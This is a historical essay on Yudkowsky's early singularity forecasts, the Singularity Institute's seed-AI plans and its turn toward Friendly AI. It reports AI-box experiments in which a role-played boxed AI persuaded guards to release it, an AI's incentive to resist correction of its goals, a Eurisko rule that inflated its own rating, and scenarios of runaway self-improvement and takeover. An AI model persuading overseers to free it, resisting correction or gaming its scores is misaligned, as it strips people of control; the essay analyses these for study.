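The new estimate is large enough to explain the whole change of date. The next day he mentioned his old estimate, that computers would reach human equivalence in 2025, at 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computer power doubles every 18 months, dividing that figure by 1,000 brings the date forward 15 years, to 2010, and dividing it by 10,000 brings it forward 20 years, to 2005. Those are the two target years in the plan. He didn't present the calculation this way, and the plan is a year older than the message,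 so the match may be partly luck. Even so, the 2008 date depends heavily on an adjustment that he had supported only with an analogy.

His remaining reasons were faster progress and a different question about the date. Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had moved somewhat faster. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to think he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity, and for that purpose an early date is more useful than the most likely one. He warned Fehlinger that his range still went up to 2020, though 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected time.

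Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Atkins, 2001) where he had written all this up and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were. (She was not one of the two Atkinses who had helped found the institute.) She called his claims extravagant for "one of the grandest projects of all time" and said she wasn't seeing much substance. She wanted evidence for the new estimate of computing power, and preferably peer review. She also asked how people with useful talents or money to invest could get involved.

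Yudkowsky replied that evening in a second *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had drawn up a design, raised the money, hired the engineers and begun, all of which took time. He thought he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than he had been two years earlier, and he pointed to successive versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI* as proof. If she liked the argument about computing power, he wrote, she could write it up and submit it to a journal for peer review herself. He saw his own responsibility as making the best guess he could, with or without reviewers.

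This is a fair defence of guessing, because someone who has to decide what to work on can't wait for a journal to settle when AI will arrive. But within two days "figured out how to build the darn thing" had become "thought I knew how to do it", and the weaker claim is a poor reason to move a date by seventeen years. Atkins was asking for evidence that would distinguish knowing how to build a mind from feeling that one knows. Only a working program could provide that evidence, since a better design document would show only that the ideas had become more detailed.

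He also told her that before work could start, the institute needed tax-exempt status and he needed to make the design detailed enough for very intelligent engineers to work from. Then the institute had to find the money and the engineers. It received tax-exempt status that April. Two years later, in April 2003, Yudkowsky was still writing that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", according to Timelines.

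Members of the list discussed dates for the singularity again in October 2001. Dan Clemmensen still expected it in 2006, while Spike Jones thought it was about fifty years off. Clemmensen said most mainstream projections fell between 2020 and 2050, with newer ones closer to 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky's date was early but not the earliest on the list. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) corrected Clemmensen's impression that he had a single year in mind. He thought in terms of a curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020, assuming the institute existed and there was no nuclear war.

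Another member, Eugene Leitl, joked the next day that anyone who chose 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real temptation. In a further message under the same subject, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that fear of embarrassment led people to plan for 2040 when the years from 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". Without an organised effort, he would extend the range to 2025 but no further. He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, short of a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology. He knew he was taking a risk by saying so in public and accepted that he might be wrong.

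The figures from the two days agree if he meant that less than 5% of the probability lay before 2005 and less than 5% after 2020, which leaves at least 90% in between. They are also more useful than the single year of 2008, which was a target he could miss without having made a wrong forecast. The range was a forecast, and it failed because 2020 passed without a singularity. The extension to 2025 has also failed.

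The institute published nearly the same forecast in 2001. In the sentence Garfinkel quotes, it expected a "final stage AI" to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Donors who looked into the new charity could therefore read the dates as its own best guess, rather than just a young man's private opinion on a mailing list.

### Whether the race justified haste

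Nobody has yet built machines of the kind that Drexler described. If Yudkowsky split the 5% outside his 95% range evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave nanotechnology one chance in forty of arriving after 2020 at the undisturbed rate. AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology, so the order of events he feared has reversed without help from his project. His belief that nanotechnology would quickly lead to a war of extermination remains untested.

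The premise that his group could bring AI forward by ten years also failed. According to Timelines, the institute formally began developing the Flare language in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. Flare had been the easiest and most conventional project in the plan, and Yudkowsky had thought he could hand it over to somebody else.

Yudkowsky's 2000 forecast for nanotechnology failed, but his date was only a few years earlier than that of Drexler, the technology's leading advocate, so it was not eccentric among people who took the technology seriously. However, he had started from Drexler's opinion and then moved the date earlier because of announcements, which tend to be more optimistic than results. He also thought it "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both progress more slowly.

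The plan includes a method, which Yudkowsky called navigation, for judging whether haste made sense given such beliefs. For each action, one multiplies the value of each future it might lead to by the probability of that future and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, action A has a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity. For action B, the chances are 20% and 45%. If all other futures count as zero, B is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good, because B lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of a singularity by five.

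He admitted that he had never used the arithmetic, but it is easy to apply to his own project. Let *q* be the probability that nanotechnology kills everyone if no superhuman AI arrives first, *s* the probability that the project succeeds in time, and *d* the probability that the AI it builds kills everyone. Without the project, the chance of survival is 1 − *q*. With it, the chance is *s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). The difference between them is

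*s*(*q* − *d*).

The project therefore improves the odds of survival whenever the AI is less dangerous than nanotechnology, however small the chance of success. This is the sound part of Yudkowsky's argument. Someone who believed that nanotechnology was about to destroy the world would have been right to try to build an AI, even with only two programmers.

That doesn't mean they should have hurried. A more careful team is less likely to finish in time, but its AI is also less likely to kill everyone. Suppose a hasty project has a 50% chance of finishing in time and its AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, while for a careful project the chances are 30% and 5%. The table shows how many percentage points each project would add to humanity's chance of survival. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation counts only survival.

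| Chance that nanotechnology kills everyone | Hasty project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +35 | +25.5 |
| 30% | +5 | +7.5 |
| 0% | −10 | −1.5 |

With these figures, the hasty project is better only if the danger from nanotechnology is above about 43%. If the danger is zero, both projects make things worse, and the hasty one does nearly seven times as much harm as the other.

So Yudkowsky needed to believe that nanotechnology would very probably kill everyone, and he wasn't consistent about this. He wrote that his projection of the future without intervention "ends with the world being destroyed", which suggests a figure near the top of the table. A few paragraphs later, he described extinction as only a significant probability. A war that killed most people would be a horror but not final, because he thought that if any intelligent life survived in the solar system, there would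 be a singularity sooner or later.

He also needed to believe that the AI was much less dangerous than the weapons. This is the weakest part of the plan, because he gave no estimate. He was already unsure that a superintelligence would be ethical, yet he concluded from the threat of nanotechnology that "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of singularity people got. That is true only if nearly every kind is better than a nanotechnological war. An AI that killed everyone would be no better, and it would have the same weapons, since the plan required it to invent them.

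He had another reason to hurry that did not depend on nanotechnology. About 150,000 people died every day, and he expected the singularity to end this. Those deaths are a good reason not to waste time, but a weak reason to skip a year of useful safety work. They come to roughly 55 million a year, or 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. If one counts only those people and assumes that a good AI would stop all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI's chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If one also counts people who might live later, a much smaller reduction is enough.

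Given the beliefs of the time, the fear of nanotechnology could justify starting an AI project, but it could not justify indifference to what kind of AI the project produced. Yudkowsky seems to have moved towards this view, since he published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. That October, he still expected the singularity to come most probably between 2008 and 2010.

The remaining quantity is *s*, Yudkowsky's chance of success. It determines how much good the project can do and whether donors should have preferred something else, such as studying the weapons that nobody could yet describe, but it can't turn a good project into a bad one. Yudkowsky's confidence that he would succeed rested almost entirely on *Coding a Transhuman AI* and on his belief that a few brilliant programmers could turn it into a mind.

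## The AI that was to be written by hand, 1998 to 2008

*Coding a Transhuman AI* grew out of Hanson's 1998 debate on the singularity, in which the philosopher Max More accepted that machines would reach human intelligence but doubted that they would far surpass it straight away. Yudkowsky tried to list every property of an AI that would affect whether this would happen, and realised that the list needed its own page. Yudkowsky (1998) released *Coding a Transhuman AI* half finished that September so that people could use it in the debate. It used the word "Power" for a superhuman mind, and one of its joke titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

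Yudkowsky replied to More that a human-level AI would also understand its own program, which no human does. When Rob Harris asked on the mailing list how anyone could make a program "understand" something, Yudkowsky referred him to the part of the design on modules.

### A module for source code

A domain module, or "domdule", is a package of code that lets the AI handle one subject, such as chess, cash flow or English sentences. In the plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky summed up its work in four verbs: represent, notice, understand and invent. To let the AI represent a subject, programmers write data structures that match its parts. To let it notice facts, they write many small routines called codelets, each of which detects one kind of simple fact and attaches a note to each instance. Shared modules for goals, causes and similarities then combine the notes into an account of what a thing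 is for, which is what he meant by understanding. To invent something, the AI starts from a goal and works out a design that meets it.

Suppose the subject is source code, and the AI examines a short program that checks a list of 1,000 names for duplicates by comparing each name with every other.

| Ability | What the AI gets from it |
|---|---|
| Represent | A model of the program as one loop inside another, with a comparison in the middle |
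| Notice | Notes that both loops run through the same list, that the comparison tests for equality, and that it runs 499,500 times |
| Understand | The purpose is to find two equal names, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter |
| Invent | A new program that sorts the list, which puts equal names side by side, and then compares only neighbours |

Sorting 1,000 names takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and checking the neighbours takes another 999, so the new program does about a forty-fifth of the work. If the AI finds the same wasteful loop in one of its own codelets, it can make the same repair, which frees computing time to find the next one.

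Yudkowsky called the source-code module a "codic cortex", after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that picks out edges and shapes before a person consciously thinks about them. People have no such module for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) applied the analogy with the visual cortex strictly. The module would pick out small features of a program, then larger ones, and leave the rest of the mind to turn goals into designs.

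Faster loops don't by themselves make a superhuman intelligence. In his 1998 reply to More, Yudkowsky described in words the condition for a runaway, which a simple series can illustrate. Suppose each gain in the AI's ability helps it find another *k* times as large. If *k* is ½, the total levels off at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first gain. If *k* is 0.9, it levels off at ten times the first gain. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the level of ability at which the process begins to sustain itself.

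Yudkowsky expected *k* to be too small at first, because an AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can only speed up the parts it already has. Once it understood the architecture, it could design new abilities, and he guessed that nothing after that would stop it. He also raised a good objection on More's behalf, which was that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, so machines might hit a barrier at that level too. He answered that people can't rewire their own brains, so the human level is weak evidence about the limits of a mind that can. This answer weakens the case for a barrier but doesn't give a value for *k*, which nobody could measure before such a program existed.

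### Eurisko

The nearest thing to such a program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from the late 1970s. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". It stored these rules in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so a rule could alter another rule or itself. Lenat used Eurisko to design circuits. He also used it to design fleets for a science-fiction war game, and won the game's national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982.

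Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was the only real attempt so far to build a whole mind. Other researchers had modelled single abilities, such as vision or making analogies. He found it "oddly comforting" that there had been only one attempt, because it meant there was no long record of failure. But one attempt is also poor evidence that a second will succeed, particularly since the first stopped well short of a mind.

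Lenat's account was more modest. In *EURISKO* (1983), he gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament victory and the program 40%, having looked over its results and steered it as it ran. He also reported that one rule earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of the success of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, to the programming language Lisp. Its notation is so close to mathematics that small changes to short programs often produced meaningful mathematical ideas. In a subject without such a notation, a person would have to invent one first.

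Yudkowsky knew about this limit. In 1998 he wrote that Eurisko's main acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself, and he thought progress might well stall there. The codic cortex was supposed to solve this. Since a module is itself source code, an AI that was good enough at source code could write its own modules for physics, language or anything else. This is the cleverest part of the design, and it explains why he cared so much more about code than about chess or cash flow. It also made nearly the whole project depend on a single module that nobody had built.

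### Flare

The codelets had to attach notes to everything the AI looked at, including its own program, and existing programming languages made this awkward. The Singularity Institute's (2001) overview of Flare, the new language it was planning, gives the example of a program that describes a man named Bob as having two hands and two legs. Another part, which deals with society, adds that Bob has a status of 19 and the rank of captain. Flare would keep these notes in a separate compartment so that they would not interfere with the part that created Bob. A programmer could also attach notes to other notes, or to a plain number, which Python does not allow.

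Flare would store both its programs and its data as XML, a text format with nested labels. A codelet could therefore mark a loop in the AI's own program as running 499,500 times as easily as it could mark Bob as a captain. The Singularity Institute (2001) expected this to let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". In the later stages of the plan, the AI would learn to translate Flare into fast machine code and back, until it had access to every part of its own program.

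People who shared the aim disagreed with the method. Samantha Atkins could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write something so sophisticated. Leitl (2001) raised a more basic objection in *Re: PROJ: Flare*, his reply to her on 17 July 2001, a week before the launch. He expected a seed AI to need enormous computation, even by the standards of hardware ten years in the future. He described many processors with fast memory and fast connections between them, and eventually a purpose-built chip. The minds would evolve, with several competing in a simulated world.

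Leitl's hardware is much closer than Yudkowsky's to what AI companies later bought. He was wrong about the training method, since the leading systems did not come from simulated evolution, but he foresaw that computing would be the expensive part. He belonged to the same small circle as Yudkowsky and had publicly rejected the assumption that AI would be coded by hand, so not everyone in 2001 shared it.

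The institute launched the project on 23 July under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, who was to answer only to its board. It hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It admitted that Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, in which case it would have to write imitation Flare in Python. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) attributed the end of work on Flare to the institute's growing attention to Friendly AI. That is plausible, although the article gives no source. The AI team that was supposed to use the language also did not exist yet.

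### Three billiard balls

Two weeks after the launch, Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", which he described as just a powerful tool. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) then set out the order in which he would build the mind. GISAI stood for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the title of his successor to *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

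The parts first had to work separately, then together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and fix faults until the machinery produced it. They were not allowed to write code that worked only for that thought.

Next the programmers would write some concepts by hand, beginning with "three billiard balls". The AI would have to recognise three balls, imagine an example, and apply the concept to a scene. The programmers would then work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then to "number". After that they would delete the concept of three and put the AI in a simple simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, to see whether it could form the concept again by itself. Yudkowsky expected that getting the AI to form the concept of number unaided would be extremely difficult. In the background, heuristics would be improving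 other heuristics, as they had in Eurisko.

So the design included learning, and the first handwritten concepts were partly meant to be removed. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe about halfway through this sequence. Later, once it had rewritten itself in machine code, the remaining work would be "more like teaching and less like programming". This can fairly be called a hand-coded mind in the sense that people would write the architecture and the first concepts, but he did not expect programmers to type in everything it would ever know.

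Unlike most plans to build a mind, this one had milestones specific enough that somebody could have tried them and failed. The AI still had to get from tic-tac-toe to redesigning its own intelligence, and the email has no estimate of how long any of the steps would take. Timelines lists publications, appointments and fundraisers for the following years, but no working prototype of this design.

The institute published the theory instead. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described five levels, each built on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In the billiards example, code is the underlying program, and a sensory modality picks out the round objects on the table. "Three" is a concept, "there are three balls left" is a thought, and working out which one to hit first through a series of thoughts is deliberation.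 He drew on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides for the view that intelligence consists of many specialised, interdependent processes, and he did not think any single principle explained it.

If that is right, a builder has to understand a great many processes and how they fit together, and Yudkowsky concluded that the project would need genius. In the plan he had quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped to supply some of the genius himself. He thought he was more likely to find the rest among cognitive scientists and programmers than in academic AI, which he considered crippled by ideas from the 1950s. From Lenat's papers he concluded that the main talent needed was a willingness to write every feature the program required, even if that was "a bloody lot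 of work".

By April 2003 he had told his mailing list that he hoped to attract these programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The Timelines chronology presumes that this book became the Sequences, the long series of essays that LessWrong grew from. If so, one of the field's best-known bodies of writing began partly as an effort to recruit programmers for an AI that was never built.

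### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how such a machine would arrive. They wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had started two years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden runaway.

Yudkowsky still pictured a small team working in something like a basement. If the team found the right architecture, its AI might improve itself from modest beginnings until it was more powerful than the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or hours. Human evolution was one of his main pieces of evidence. Humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, yet a fairly small set of changes enabled humans to build cities and spacecraft.

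Hanson thought that brilliant insights accounted for only a small part of progress. Economies and technologies mostly grow through a great many small improvements made in different places, and competitors copy or buy most of them. He expected a capable mind to need an enormous stock of particular knowledge and skills, which he called content. A team with a better architecture would still have to acquire the content, and would probably get much of it from others. The team might do well, but it would not get far ahead of everyone else in a week.

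Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most usefully about why Eurisko, which could modify its own rules, had not gone into runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad possibilities in a search. Hanson pointed to Lenat's next project, Cyc, begun in 1984, in which staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Lenat started it after concluding that programs learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge, and Hanson thought this was a good lesson to draw.

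Eurisko lacked both insight and knowledge, so neither man could use that one old program to settle the matter. They were closer than they seemed on how much of an AI people would have to build by hand. Hanson expected that people might first reach human-level machines by copying brains in software, but the AI project he praised relied, if anything, more on handwork than Yudkowsky's did. In 2008 it was still respectable to think that people would have to put the knowledge in themselves.

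### How people in fact made capable AI

A trained neural network is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In a language model, these numbers start out random. A computer feeds in a passage of text, the formula gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a fixed rule shifts every number slightly to make what actually came next more probable. The computer repeats this for an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks, but nobody writes a symbol for a concept such as "three" at any stage.

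*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) described GPT-3, the OpenAI model that convinced many people that this method would achieve a lot. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 300 billion pieces of text. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. In January 2001, Yudkowsky believed he could build a mind on a network of ordinary computers. A thousand processors of that time, each performing a billion operations a second, would have needed about 10,000 years to train GPT-3. His own design might still have run on them, since a program that starts with well-chosen concepts might need much less computing. But a small charity in 2001 could not have used the method that later worked, however bright its programmers were.

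In the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that building a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", nor of simple principles and a lot of knowledge. He was criticising earlier researchers who had hoped for a short cut, and did not himself expect a single algorithm to be enough. Yet GPT-3 came about in roughly that way, from a few simple principles, a lot of hardware and a lot of knowledge. Modern laboratories do employ many brilliant programmers, but they work on running the training across thousands of chips and choosing what to train on, and leave the contents of the mind to the training.

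In 1998 he acknowledged that raw computing power might affect a seed AI's progress as much as all the complexities of its architecture. In the plan, he wanted programmers to write "scalable" software that improves whenever it runs on a faster machine, and he gave Deep Blue as an example. He missed that learning might also improve with faster machines, although Moravec had argued in 1998 that more powerful machines favour programs that set their own parameters.

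The result of the 2008 debate is also mixed. Hanson was right that a capable mind would need a vast amount of content and that acquiring it would be expensive. But people had already written most of that content down for other purposes, so nobody had to enter it by hand the way Lenat's staff did. In 2017, after the program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games, Yudkowsky argued that events had gone further in his direction than he had expected, because a simple general method had succeeded without the accumulated content. His argument is fair for Go, where a program can generate endless practice by playing itself, but less persuasive for language models, which depend heavily on what people have written.

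### Source code as the natural domain

Yudkowsky's best guess was that AI would first become really useful in programming. In January 2000 he called source code "the natural domain of AI, the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". He advised against trying to replace human experts in general. He wanted to sell AI as a quiet programming tool that would find bugs, cut the cost of software and eventually write programs from instructions in ordinary language. Each improvement would pay for itself and bring the AI closer to understanding its own program.

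GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, is much like the quiet assistant that Yudkowsky had described. It ran on a version of Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

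AI has also improved the code that trains AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select which changes to keep. The system sped up a routine used in training Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. This is an early case of the feedback Yudkowsky wanted from his source-code module, in which AI speeds up AI development.

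Yudkowsky was right that AI would do well at code, but partly for reasons he did not give. He thought programmers could equip it with a sense that humans lack. Trained networks do well largely because there is a great deal of code to learn from and because a computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests. They may still have acquired something like the sense he had in mind. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, that appears when code contains a mistake, in several programming languages. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model predicted an error message for correct code. The pattern resembles one of Yudkowsky's codelets for noticing things, except that it came out of training and researchers had to search for it afterwards.

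### Which dangers depended on the design

Only some of the dangers that the founders described depend on a machine of this kind. The sudden takeover from a basement depends on it heavily, because it requires an AI that runs on modest hardware and can read and rewrite everything that makes it intelligent. A trained network can read the short program that runs it, but its abilities lie in billions of numbers that nobody, including the network, can read like source code. To produce a better mind, it has to help with experiments and then with training a successor, which takes time and a great many chips. Other people can notice this work, and may be doing the same themselves.

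People who still expect runaway self-improvement reply that the route to it doesn't matter. I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, and he said nothing about who would write the code. An AI might also find a way to train its successors with much less computing power, in which case the need for chips would restrain it less. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini supports this view insofar as AI is really helping to improve AI. But that work sped up a long training run on a very large company's computers, whereas the original timetable imagined an AI improving itself within hours in a basement. That timetable has therefore lost most of its support, even if the general argument has not.

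In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes by making events more probable. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out. Each condition added to the wish still allows some other disaster, because what people care about is too complicated to write down in a few lines. This is an alarming problem if programmers have to write an AI's goals by hand.

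In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would. He argued that early writers had treated specifying human values as a large part of the problem, so they should now admit that this part had turned out easier than they expected. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value, and that the difficulty was making it care about those values.

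Both have a point, because a hand-coded machine posed two difficulties. Programmers had to describe a good outcome and build a mind that would pursue it. Training on human writing has made the description much easier to obtain, and Barnett is right to count that as progress. But a system that can recognise a good outcome won't necessarily try to bring it about. Vinge's fears that competition would push people to build such machines anyway, and that nobody could keep a much faster mind locked up, don't depend on how the machines are programmed.

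The precautions depended on hand-coding more than the dangers did. In the milestones of August 2001, Yudkowsky insisted that the structure of the AI's Friendliness be complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or showed much creativity in modelling itself. Programmers who had written the goal system could at least have checked that every planned part was there. The developers of a trained network have no such list of parts, but they can test what it does, retrain it when they dislike the result, and look for informative patterns in its numbers. Optimists think this is better because developers can correct behaviour without first solving the theory of goals. Pessimists answer that a system may behave well in tests for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere, and that its developers can't simply look up which reasons it has.

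## How the institute's aim changed, 2001 to 2026

The institute changed direction twice, roughly a decade apart, but short histories tend to describe only one change, from speeding AI up to making it safe. In August 2001, Yudkowsky wanted the AI's Friendliness to be complete before the AI could rewrite itself freely. A few years earlier he had seen no need for this, because he expected any superhuman mind to work out what was right and do it. By the end of 2002, he had decided that the machine he originally wanted would have been a disaster. He and the institute still hoped to build a safe one, and they gave up that hope so gradually that the aim remained in the institute's tax return for 2024.

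### An argument that could not lose

By September 1998, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that ethical superhuman minds would spare people, but he did not treat this as a reason to stop. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that the chance of a bad outcome for people could be anywhere between 0% and 90% without much affecting his dedication.

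He could think this because of an argument about the meaning of life. If anything really matters, a superintelligence will find out what does more reliably than people could, and will act on it. If nothing matters, a world in which an AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one. So building the AI might do good and could do no harm.

In symbols, let *m* be the probability that things matter in a way that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and respect, and let *V* be the value of what such a mind would then do. The expected gain from building it is *mV*, which is positive however small *m* is. But human lives might matter even though a very intelligent mind need not care about them. If the probability of that is *r*, and the loss would be *L*, the expected gain becomes

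*mV* − *rL*.

If *V* and *L* are equal, building the AI is a mistake whenever *r* is larger than *m*. The original argument worked only because it set *r* to zero.

In *Yudkowsky’s Coming of Age*, a series of twelve autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky made much the same criticism of his younger self. He traced the error to an assumption that every possible mind could be persuaded of what is right. He also explained why his early critics had not helped. People on a transhumanist mailing list had told him that morality was arbitrary, or that a superintelligence would seize everything because everyone acts out of self-interest. He found these arguments easy to refute and took this as support for his own view, although refuting bad arguments for fearing AI does not provide a good reason to trust it.

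### Friendliness as a fallback

In 2000, Yudkowsky began to plan for the possibility that life had no meaning, in which case he wanted the AI to have decent goals to fall back on. He later said that he thought he was making a good plan more complete rather than correcting a bad one. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that in 2001 he kept "finding new justifications for just the same plan he pursued before".

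This work led to *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June 2001. It addressed a problem with any AI that has a fixed goal. If programmers tell the AI to pursue A, and later realise that they should have said B, the AI has a reason to resist the correction, because it would then produce less A. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its goals as a best guess at what the programmers were trying to convey, and their later statements as evidence about what they meant.

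An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. The AI is 90% sure that the programmers meant A and 10% sure that they meant B. It believes that they would say "B" 99% of the time if they meant B, but only 1% of the time if they meant A. When they say "B", its probability that they meant B becomes

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

The AI now tries to do B. It also has a reason to keep listening to the programmers, because they may know something else about its goals that it doesn't.

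This was an advance on expecting an AI to discover morality by itself, and researchers still work on versions of the idea. But somebody has to define what counts as evidence about the programmers' intentions, and a mistake in that definition may be hard to correct. Yudkowsky himself later raised the related objection that once the AI has learned everything it can from its programmers, it learns nothing new from their protests, so it may overrule them.

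*Creating Friendly AI* treated it as an open question whether a superhuman mind "will benefit the world". By then the institute was also beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects, according to the announcement of its tax-exempt status that the Foresight Institute carried in April 2001. Safety was therefore part of the institute's public work within a year of its founding, alongside the plan to build AI.

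In March 2002, Yudkowsky began a series of experiments to see whether an AI locked in a computer could persuade a person to let it out. He played the AI in a typed conversation, and another person played the guard. The guard let him out in all three experiments that Timelines lists, the last in 2005. The experiments are better evidence of Yudkowsky's persuasiveness than of anything about AI, but they confirm that he was thinking about dangerous AIs some months before the date he later gave for his change of mind.

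### Late 2002

Yudkowsky had believed that all superintelligences would be good. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he finally gave up this belief when he understood the general idea of an optimization process. Such a process has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. It chooses the actions that its model predicts will score best. Improving the model makes the process more powerful but doesn't change the utility function, so a mind could be far more intelligent than any human and still devote itself to something worthless. Not every mind has to work this way, but one possible exception was enough to refute his belief.

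In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the realisation to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done. He compared himself to a man who had intended to build a gun, load it, put it to his head and pull the trigger. He did not think that having no code to run excused him. He also did not want to say that he had nearly destroyed the world, because he thought that would flatter him. He concluded that he should not have gone ahead until he positively knew that it was safe.

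He wrote down these memories about six years later, and warned readers that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader who had followed his work commented that most of it had happened about a year earlier. The 1998 message and *Creating Friendly AI* independently confirm where he started and the direction in which he moved, but his own recollection is the main evidence for the moment in late 2002. The story is unflattering and he told it voluntarily, which lends it some credibility. But he was by then teaching people how to reason better, and a story about escaping his own mistakes suited that purpose well.

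He has since told readers to assume that a different person wrote anything he published in 2001 or earlier, and has called his writing from 2002 and 2003 borderline. The warning is fair for his philosophy, but his plans changed less sharply.

### Still looking for programmers

The lesson of 2002 set a condition for building an AI but did not rule it out. In March 2004, the institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director and asked him to build a community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. That May, Yudkowsky described a new goal for such an AI in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He wanted it to do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He joked that the paper would be out of date by late June.

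In 2011, Yudkowsky still hoped to assemble a team. That February, institute staff spoke to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Notes on Open Philanthropy's website record that Yudkowsky would attend a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. He hoped to make the contacts he would need for a Friendly AI team "down the line".

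By then he had been looking for such people for at least eight years. Brandon Reinhart, a potential donor with no ties to the institute, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and published the results in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research, and from 2006 it paid him a salary. The institute's income rose sharply around that time. In 2007, three donors gave it a total of $323,000, slightly more than the $300,000 Yudkowsky had wanted in 2000 to employ two programmers for three years. Reinhart put the cost of the 2007 Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference, at $101,577.

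So by 2007 the institute could probably have paid for the small beginning described in the original plan, but it no longer had a design to start from. Yudkowsky had published an account of how to build a mind, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, but he had noted on his website, apparently before the end of 2006, that he no longer considered its theory useful. He also now wanted proof of safety that he did not know how to provide, and more programmers would not have solved either problem.

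### What the tax returns record

American charities state their purpose each year on a tax form, Form 990. The Timelines chronology quotes the institute's early statements, and the table shows how the role of building AI in them changed.

| Tax years | Stated purpose | Place of building |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
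| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a research community | The main aim, with others beside it |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology | Possible, but not explicit |
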